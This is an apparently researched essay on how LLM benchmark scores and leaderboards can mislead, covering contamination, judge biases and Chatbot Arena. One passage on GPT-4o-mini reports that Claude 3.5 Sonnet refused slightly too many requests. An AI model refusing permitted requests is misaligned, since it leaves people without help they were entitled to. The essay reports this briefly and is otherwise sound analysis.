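A small part of a dataset mix can have a large effect on a benchmark score. The model scored 27.0 on GSM8K when trained on ShareGPT alone and 40.5 when trained on the full mix, in which CoT provides about one answer token in forty. A developer could therefore raise a mathematics score by adding a modest dataset, without changing much else about the model.

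### The ranking depends on which tests count

Training on ShareGPT gives an average of 42.0 across the six tests, compared with 39.2 for the human mix. Without AlpacaEval, the ShareGPT average falls to 36.3, below the human mix's 40.1. ShareGPT's 35.5-point lead on AlpacaEval outweighs the human mix's leads of 11.5 points on GSM8K and 16.5 on TyDiQA.

If AlpacaEval has weight w and the other five tests share the rest equally, ShareGPT's lead over the human mix is

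lead = 35.5w − 3.8(1 − w)

The difference is zero when AlpacaEval's weight, w, is about 0.10. A plain average of six tests gives AlpacaEval a weight of 0.17, so ShareGPT scores higher. Equal weights don't give tests equal influence, because scores vary much more on some tests than on others. Across the twelve datasets and two mixes, AlpacaEval scores span 67 points, while MMLU scores span only 20.

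Wang and colleagues also scored the models on TruthfulQA separately. Replacing AlpacaEval with TruthfulQA in the average changes the winner too, putting ShareGPT ahead again, by 40.2 to 38.7. TruthfulQA was one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's four tests, though the leaderboard scored it differently.

Whether fine-tuning improves a model depends on the tests used. On the five-test average, LLaMA 13B scored lower after fine-tuning on eight of the twelve datasets than it did untuned. GPT4-Alpaca was one of those eight, but on the six-test average it ranked second among the single datasets, behind ShareGPT.

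Scores also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. On MMLU without examples, Tülu 65B scored 59.2, half a point above the untuned LLaMA 65B. With five examples, as on the leaderboard, it scored 60.8, and the untuned model scored 63.3. Without examples, an untuned model may lose points by giving answers in the wrong form. Fine-tuning and solved examples both address that problem, so fine-tuning looks better on tests that leave the examples out.

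Wang and colleagues also report averages over two versions of each test except AlpacaEval, such as MMLU with and without examples. These averages reverse the order of their two best 65B models. Tülu leads ShareGPT 56.7 to 56.3 in the main results but trails 47.0 to 48.1 in the fuller set. The two models tie on GSM8K when they write out their reasoning, but ShareGPT scores 23.0 to Tülu's 10.0 when they answer without doing so.

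### The base model's share

Wang and colleagues also trained several base models on the Tülu mix, which shows how much the base model contributes to a score. The table adds each base model's pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimate this in *Training on the Test Task* as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| Base model | Pretraining compute (10²² operations) | Six tests, Tülu mix | Five tests, untuned | Five tests, Tülu mix |
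|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.7 | 22.2 | – | 21.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.2 | 26.2 | – | 26.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.0 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 | 45.2 | 33.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0 | 45.7 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.6 | 52.9 | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA 33B | 27.3 | 54.1 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 54.8 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

The four models of about 7B parameters had identical fine-tuning, but their averages on the six tests range from 22.2 to 45.7. Across the whole table, scores always rise with pretraining compute. LLaMA 13B has more parameters than Llama 2 7B but was trained on less text, so the two used almost the same amount of compute, and their scores are half a point apart.

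Fine-tuning also helped less as the base model got stronger. It added 9.5 points to LLaMA 7B's five-test average but only 1.6 to LLaMA 65B's. On those tests, the untuned 33B model beat the tuned 13B model, and the untuned 65B model beat the tuned 33B model. For LLaMA 13B, the best mix raised the average by 9.3 points and the worst dataset lowered it by the same amount. A developer with a reasonable dataset could therefore gain more on these tests by using a larger base model than by improving the data further.

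The comparison across sizes is not perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate for the two largest LLaMA models and cut their training examples off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. These changes may have reduced those models' gains a little, but they can't explain how the untuned models ranked.

Fine-tuning can still lower a strong model's scores. When Hugging Face introduced its new tests in 2024, Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and its instruct version scored 4.92. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's unusually extensive fine-tuning had affected the model's expert knowledge. It had also seen chat models score lower than their base models on competition mathematics, apparently because they had become too wordy.

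### Three reasons a score can rise

A model's benchmark score may rise after fine-tuning for three different reasons, and readers can't tell from the leaderboard score alone which one applies. Fine-tuning may have brought out a skill that the base model had but seldom used, which will also help with other tasks. The developer may have trained the model on the test task, with data similar to the test's. Or the fine-tuning data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination.

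ShareGPT's effect on LLaMA 13B looks mostly like the first case. ShareGPT users were not preparing a model for GSM8K or HumanEval, but LLaMA 13B improved on both after training on their conversations. Wang and colleagues took results like this as evidence that imitation data can teach more than a chatbot's style if it covers a wide range of skills. But they did not search the conversations for test questions, so they could not rule out contamination.

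CoT probably affects GSM8K scores because it trains the model on the test task. MosaicML lists the GSM8K data it used for MPT-30B-Instruct under the name "cot_submix_original/cot_gsm8k", which suggests that chain-of-thought collections like CoT have a GSM8K section. If Wang and colleagues' sample included that section, the model had been trained on problems written for the same purpose as the test problems, with the reasoning laid out in much the same way.

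MosaicML's use of 11% mathematics data in MPT-30B-Instruct was legitimate. The company disclosed the data and could not have gained rank from it, since the Open LLM Leaderboard did not include GSM8K until months later. The added data is also useful to anyone who wants a model for school mathematics. But a comparison of its GSM8K score with that of Falcon-40B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data was nearly all chat, does not show that MosaicML had the better base model for reasoning.

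Flan V2 shows that fine-tuning can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. The dataset raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.3 to 50.6. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), Google kept MMLU out of the Flan data and removed 44 related tasks, so leaked questions are an unlikely cause. But Flan contains many other multiple-choice questions, which may have taught the model how such tests work. The gain shrinks from 8.3 points to 4.8 when the prompt includes five solved examples, as would be expected if this explained part of the gain.

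When Hugging Face reported contamination in 2024, it used the term for both training on test data and training on "data very similar to benchmark data". Its two main examples were GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For GSM8K, similar data could mean the benchmark's published training problems. TruthfulQA has no training set, so a developer who fine-tuned on it had trained on the test.

### Contamination in fine-tuning data

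In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna for examples of 16 classification tasks. They looked for typical wordings of each task and read the matches by hand, which was feasible only because the datasets were small. In Alpaca's data they found eight examples of SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and four of a task about metaphors in news headlines. In Vicuna's data they found about 30 examples of each of three tasks that involve judging how two texts are related.

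In all five cases the tuned model scored higher than LLaMA, by 7 to 15 points. Where Li and Flanigan found no examples, scores fell by about two points on average. This fits their argument that a few examples can help a lot, but it is weak evidence for any single task, because Alpaca gained 24 points on one task without any examples in its data and Vicuna lost 23 on another. Their definition of "task contamination" includes ordinary training examples, so much of what they found may be training on the test task rather than on test questions.

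Searching the training data is reliable when it finds examples of a task, but it misses many because the same task can appear in a different format or under different keywords. Li and Flanigan also asked models to produce examples of a task and checked whether a model's output matched a dataset's answer word for word, but these methods miss many cases too. Comparing scores on datasets from before and after a model's training catches more cases but gives false alarms, since scores can differ for other reasons. The comparison showed stronger signs of contamination in OpenAI's GPT-3 series than in the open models.

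Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a clearer case of leaked test questions. Code-Alpaca, which is part of the Tülu mix, contained rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems, or about 21 of the 164. An OpenAI model generated the dataset, so its creator may not have known the problems were there.

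Most developers checked for contamination by searching for shared strings of text. OpenAI counted 13 consecutive shared words as a match for GPT-3 and 50 consecutive shared characters for GPT-4. These checks can miss paraphrases. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", which Yang and colleagues reworded so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the solution stay the same, but a search for ten consecutive shared words finds no match.

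String matching also produces false alarms. Two MMLU questions about group theory can match because they share answer options such as "True, True" and "False, False", even though they ask about different theorems. The main alternative converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags pairs whose numbers are close. This method catches paraphrases but has trouble distinguishing them from different questions on the same subject.

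For each test question, Yang and colleagues' program retrieves the training examples with the most similar embeddings, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a rewording of the question. They used it to find the HumanEval problems in Code-Alpaca.

To test how much paraphrased test questions could inflate scores, they trained Llama 2 13B only on such questions, with 16 passes through the MMLU set. Its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU. A version trained on a Chinese translation of MMLU still scored 80.9 in English. These are extreme cases. In the Tülu mix, 21 leaked problems would be spread among nearly half a million examples, with two passes through the data.

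It is unclear how much the leak affected Wang and colleagues' results. Code-Alpaca raised LLaMA 13B's HumanEval score by 5.6 points, or about nine problems, so the 21 leaked problems could account for the whole gain. But GPT4-Alpaca raised the score by eight points, and Yang and colleagues do not report a leak in that dataset. Scoring the models again without the 21 problems would show how much the leak affected the results, but neither paper reports doing this.

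Later developers checked their data more systematically. For *Tülu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI searched for sequences of eight tokens shared between training prompts and test questions. It checked only the prompts because developers often replace a dataset's answers. It counted a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. *Tülu 3* reports that string matching worked better than embeddings, which could not reliably distinguish paraphrases from questions that were only similar. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), the final mix had 939,344 examples, chosen from more than 23 million candidate prompts, and still included data from Flan V2 and OpenAssistant.

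### Choosing the luckiest model

Scores can also be inflated when the training data contains no test questions. *ConStat* (2024) detects contamination by comparing a model's scores on a test and on a similar reference test. It estimated that the three highest-ranked 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had scores inflated by more than 10% on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC.

*ConStat* suggests selection as one possible cause. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and many developers merged existing ones, often choosing the settings that gave the best test scores. Suppose 1,000 equally good models each have a 50% chance of correctly answering each of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Their scores would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the highest would probably be about 54.5%, several points above average even though that model was no better than the others.

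This calculation treats the models' mistakes as independent, but many of the models share a base, so their mistakes are correlated. It also explains only part of an effect above 10%. But it applies to honest developers too. QLoRA made fine-tuning cheap enough for a small team to try dozens of dataset mixes. If the team chose among them by their leaderboard scores, the published score was too high on average, even with clean data.

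### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that nobody can effectively detect or forbid training on the test task, so they propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. They liken this to the response to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

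They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the same harness and settings as the leaderboard. To compare models released before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal compute. The difference was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

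Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and separately on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. The newer models had probably already been trained on similar material. Some developers had begun adding instruction data to pretraining, and others had chosen their pretraining data by its effect on test scores.

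The same research also helps distinguish training on the test task from contamination. ARC and HellaSwag normally score the text of each answer without showing the model the list of options, and newer models had no advantage on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models were well ahead. Scoring MMLU without the lettered options removed their lead there. Most of that lead seems to have come from skill at multiple-choice tests, because if newer models had memorised MMLU's answers, changing the format should not have erased it so completely.

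When every model received the same fine-tuning, the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so Pythia looked far worse than Llama 2 or Qwen 1.5. Afterwards, all three families performed about as well as their pretraining compute predicted. This agrees with the order of base models in Wang and colleagues' results, where every model had also received the same fine-tuning. A base model from early 2023 with an MMLU score near 25 may therefore have learned more than its score suggested.

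Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 24 tests and 61 models, including instruct models. They fine-tuned each model separately for each test, 1,464 times in all, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

After the models had equal practice, the average τ between two tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two tests agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. A single underlying factor, which rises with pretraining compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

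### Objections to equal practice

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning how well it does after further training, from its performance as released. Equal practice measures potential, which matters to a company choosing a base model to fine-tune. Most leaderboard users wanted to know about performance as released, which matters to someone who wants to download a chatbot and use it as is. Equal practice would erase much of what the chatbot's developer had contributed. On one test of factual questions, Gemma-2-9B ranked first and its instruct version 17th, but after equal practice they ranked first and second. On the 2023 leaderboard, which was full of models built on LLaMA, equal practice might have produced little more than a ranking of base models.

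The choice of tests may also have made the results look better. Zhang and colleagues left out six tests because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving these out is a sensible way to avoid noise, but it also removes cases where the method works badly. They also acknowledge the cost of fine-tuning and the lack of training data for many newer tests.

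The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They also point out that the training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while the benchmark tests knowledge. If the practice data suits some models better than others, fine-tuning on it before testing adds a new bias to the comparison.

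Wang and Heckel's alternative needs one solved example. Reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the form of the task. The method then trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question repeatedly, and reinforcement learning rewards its most common answer. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a test and found that the models did almost equally well on the other half.

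They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models were 27 points ahead of their base on average, but the gap almost disappeared once all the models had equal practice with the test. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were an exception and kept a consistent lead. So training on a stronger model's answers can add something that practice with the test does not, which supports Wang, Ivison and colleagues' more hopeful view of imitation data. It is unknown whether the imitation data of 2023, which had shorter answers and much less reasoning, did the same.

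### Whether a small lead means anything

The research firm SemiAnalysis accused the Open LLM Leaderboard of tricking developers into making models that were useless in practice. Lambert, who had helped build the leaderboard, replied in Interconnects that experts know a small win on benchmarks "probably means something", even if judging a base model takes much broader testing. Companies with some experience could run their own tests on the models they found there. Without the leaderboard, they would have had trouble finding a good model from an unknown developer.

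The experiments partly support Lambert. A high average on fixed tests usually indicated a strong base model, and a strong base model improved almost everything else. But when two fine-tuned models share a base, a small lead is much harder to interpret. The choice of dataset moved LLaMA 13B's average by as much as nine points in either direction, and choosing different tests could reverse the ranking. A one-point lead might mean that the model is a better assistant, that its training data included a few thousand multiple-choice questions, or that it was the best of many attempts.

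Lambert also thought that the most practical users would look at the base models and ignore most of the fine-tuned ones. For these users, Zhang and colleagues found a way to compare base models that takes fewer resources than any of these tests. They measured how well each model predicted recent web text that it could not have seen in training. Rankings by this measure agreed with the rankings after equal practice with an average τ of 0.78, which means that about 89% of pairs of models were in the same order. For instruct models, τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text even as its test scores rise.

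## What rankings by human votes and AI judges reward

Fixed tests could not show whether people would like a chatbot's answers. Developers needed a person or a model to judge the answers, and in 2023 they often used GPT-4.

### Where "90% of ChatGPT's quality" came from

The best-known result of this kind was the claim by LMSYS that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, such as role-play, estimation and coding, and collected answers from Vicuna and four other models. It then put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. These are the totals over the 80 questions:

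| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92% that LMSYS rounded down to 90%. Even LLaMA 13B, which had no fine-tuning, got 74% of Vicuna's points, so a very poor assistant can score high on this scale, and the ratio doesn't measure relative quality. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 saw beside it. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

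LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, which were also Vicuna's weak subjects. The 90% figure still spread widely.

### MT-Bench and GPT-4's reliability as a judge

Three months later the same group published a proper study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 80 new questions by hand, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of ten, and a model's MT-Bench score is the average.

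Zheng and colleagues looked for biases in the judge. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice to get pairs of similar quality, then showed each pair to GPT-4 in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and preferred whichever answer came first for another 30%. They also padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only two cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred it in 21. On mathematics, GPT-4 marked a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 gradings. That fell to three when it first solved the problem separately and then used its solution as a reference for grading.

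Despite these faults, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The judges were 58 experts, mostly graduate students. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 matched a human judge 85% of the time, and two humans matched 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With these included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, while guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and nearly 100% when they were far apart. It was therefore least reliable at ranking models that were close together on a leaderboard.

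Agreement with human readers also doesn't show that the readers are right. Zheng and colleagues compared MT-Bench and MMLU scores for models built from LLaMA, including versions of Vicuna trained on different amounts of ShareGPT data.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
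| Vicuna 7B, small selection | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna 13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not published | 70.0 | 7.94 |

The small selection of about 3,000 conversations produced nearly all of Vicuna 7B's gain on MT-Bench but added only two points on MMLU. The rest of the data added almost ten points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have seen almost no benefit from it.

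Vicuna also did worse on MT-Bench than on the original test. Vicuna 13B got 80% of GPT-3.5's score, and the gap varied widely by subject. Averaged over its opponents, Vicuna won 47.5% of comparisons in the humanities, close to GPT-3.5's 53.8%, but only 18% in mathematics, against GPT-3.5's 63.8%.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one or declares a tie, and only then sees which models they were. The site uses no fixed questions and no AI judge. LMSYS collected about 30,000 votes in the first month.

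A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site gives each model a rating R, on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the preference formula from InstructGPT with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. At first LMSYS used the Elo system from chess, which updates the ratings after each vote:

new R_A = R_A + K · (S − P)

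S is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. P is the probability of A winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K scales the change in rating. Beating a strong opponent therefore earns more than beating a weak one. One drawback is that the final ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive. LMSYS later changed to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), Bradley–Terry assumes that the sample of contests is unbiased, that every model is linked to every other through some chain of opponents, and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

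A recent ranking shows how small the differences can be. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's weekly results, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The exponent is −7/400, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 0.96, and Carbon should win 51% of votes between the two. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1488. Carbon should beat it 56% of the time, which is only five or six more wins in a hundred than an even split. The margins of error were ten points for Carbon and five for Argon, so even the order of the first two was uncertain.

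### The False Promise study

Gudibande and colleagues demonstrated a more basic weakness of human votes in May 2023, when they tested whether models that imitated ChatGPT had gained its abilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old 1.5B model from OpenAI, and LLaMA 7B and 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Then 71 crowd workers compared these models' responses with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged the responses to each of 255 prompts, and the majority decided.

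The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first. But the ratings hardly improved with more imitation data, though they did improve with a larger base model. Ratings by GPT-4 followed the same pattern.

On fixed tests, however, the imitation models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which consists of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia.

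| Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B | Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the last row, Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples from the test's validation set and had it write 6,000 more questions and answers in the same style. Training on these closed most of the gap. They concluded that copying one narrow skill is feasible, but that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take an enormous and far more varied dataset.

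As with TyDiQA, the scoring probably exaggerates both changes, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, which penalises full sentences. The 6,000 examples instead trained the model to answer in a few words. They can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so a good part of the rise from 20 to 27 must have come from better use of information already in LLaMA. The study's main finding doesn't depend on the size of the drop. Crowd workers had rated the imitation model level with ChatGPT, but it was well behind on factual questions.

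To explain why the crowd workers missed this, the researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's as the training data grew. The last column shows how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt resemble each other, which is about as close as any imitator could get.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
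| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model matched ChatGPT's tone after training on 20 million tokens, and almost matched its use of lists by 150 million. In one of the paper's examples, both models answer a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is entirely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject and has a few minutes can judge only the presentation. The study left out coding prompts because the workers could not reliably check the answers.

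### Whether imitation data can teach skills

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's output. Wang and colleagues, writing at about the same time, agreed that base models mattered most and that open models had not caught up. But after comparing twelve datasets, they believed that imitation data could also teach skills if it was varied enough.

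The MMLU scores of Zheng and colleagues conflict more directly with the results of Gudibande and colleagues, because both groups used ShareGPT data. Trained on the full dataset, Vicuna 7B scored 47.1, the same as an untuned LLaMA almost twice its size. Gudibande and colleagues found no such gain on the same test with the same number of solved examples. The two groups prepared their conversations differently and used different training settings, and Vicuna's full dataset was more than twice as large. Neither paper establishes which of these differences mattered. Some of Vicuna's gain may also have come from training on exam questions that users had pasted into ChatGPT.

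Later distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's output, has gone further than the 2023 study predicted. Models tuned on the output of DeepSeek's R1 are the clearest case. They kept their lead even when Wang and Heckel gave every model equal preparation for the test. DeepSeek had stronger base models and had checked the answers to reasoning problems, which nobody had done with ShareGPT. So imitation can transfer a way of working through a problem. The 2023 warning holds up better for factual knowledge, because a chain of reasoning can't supply a date that the base model never learned.

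### AlpacaEval and the reward for length

AlpacaEval became a popular way to rank open models because it was cheap and automatic. Its 805 instructions come from five earlier evaluations, including the 80 that GPT-4 had written for Vicuna. The GPT-4 judge sees the model's answer and a baseline model's in random order. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the score as

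win rate = 100 × average over x of f(x)

where f(x) is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to instruction x. If the probabilities for three instructions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%. The baseline was text-davinci-003 in 2023 and later GPT-4 Turbo.

When Wang and colleagues ran their own models through this test, the results bore little relation to those on the fixed tests. LLaMA 13B trained on ShareGPT alone won 70.5% of its comparisons, while Tülu 65B, five times as large and trained on a broader mix, won 61.8%. The 7B ShareGPT model won 62.4%, about the same as Tülu 65B. On school mathematics problems, however, Tülu 65B answered 59% correctly and the 13B model 27%.

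Wang and colleagues found that, among the 13B models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers, so the models with the longest and most varied answers nearly always scored highest. They did not think token counts alone explained GPT-4's judgments. The long answers in the training data came mostly from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers may well have been better as well as longer, and a correlation can't separate length from quality.

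In the human evaluation of Tülu, eighteen researchers and students judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on the human-written mix, 48.6% to 43.4%, but the human judges found more of the 65B model's answers acceptable. The 65B model had the lower win rate even though its plainer answers were more often right.

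### Correcting for length and style

To separate length from quality, Dubois and colleagues changed only the instructions given to a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's designers had known that the judge favored long answers but had left the bias in because people showed a similar one. Developers could exploit this bias once the test became a public ranking.

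Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the reward model's loss. θ_m and θ_b are the general quality of the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so doubling an answer that is already long has little effect. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the middle term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities.

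Suppose a model's quality term is −0.5, φ is 1, and its answers are longer than the baseline's by s. If we ignore the last term, the sum is −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, which gives a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 38%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 2.1's range went from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%, so it could still gain 12 points by writing more. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a very brief answer can leave out something the user wanted. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that asking one model for different lengths still moved its corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

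The correction changed the ranking a lot. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The open models trained with RLHF fell furthest, which suggests that their developers had been benefiting from the bias, intentionally or not. Dubois and colleagues also report that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The higher correlation is also weak evidence that the bias is gone, because the Arena's voters like long answers too.

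The Arena's organisers had to deal with that preference in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came close to the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looks through its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and markdown (the formatting for headings, lists and bold text) affect the votes and adjusts the ratings accordingly. The ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect. After the project was renamed LMArena, its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

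These adjustments correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. A confident tone, which the imitation models had copied from ChatGPT almost perfectly, is harder to count than bullet points. The adjustments can also overcorrect. If better models tend to organise their answers better, the regression may attribute part of their quality to formatting. Arena, as the project is now called, acknowledges a similar problem with tone, because its analysis is observational and cheerful answers may simply be better.

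AI judges have the same problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares their preferences with results on a large collection of fixed tests and finds no correlation with the concrete measures of alignment. A developer who trains a model to score well with such a judge, as many did after 2023, can't assume that the model has improved in any other way.

### The 2025 dispute over private testing

By 2025 companies were using Chatbot Arena to promote new models. That April, a scandal drew attention to how they did it, because the version of Meta's Llama 4 that had ranked near the top was not the one Meta released to the public. Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience with it prompted the study.

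Singh and colleagues' most serious complaint was about private testing. Some companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from any university. To show the possible effect, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

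They also found that the site sampled models unequally. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. More contests mean more user prompts for the developer to learn from. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This could distort the ratings, because models removed early never competed against newer ones.

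To test whether training on Arena conversations helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of them. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the Arena's style, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for performance on other tasks.

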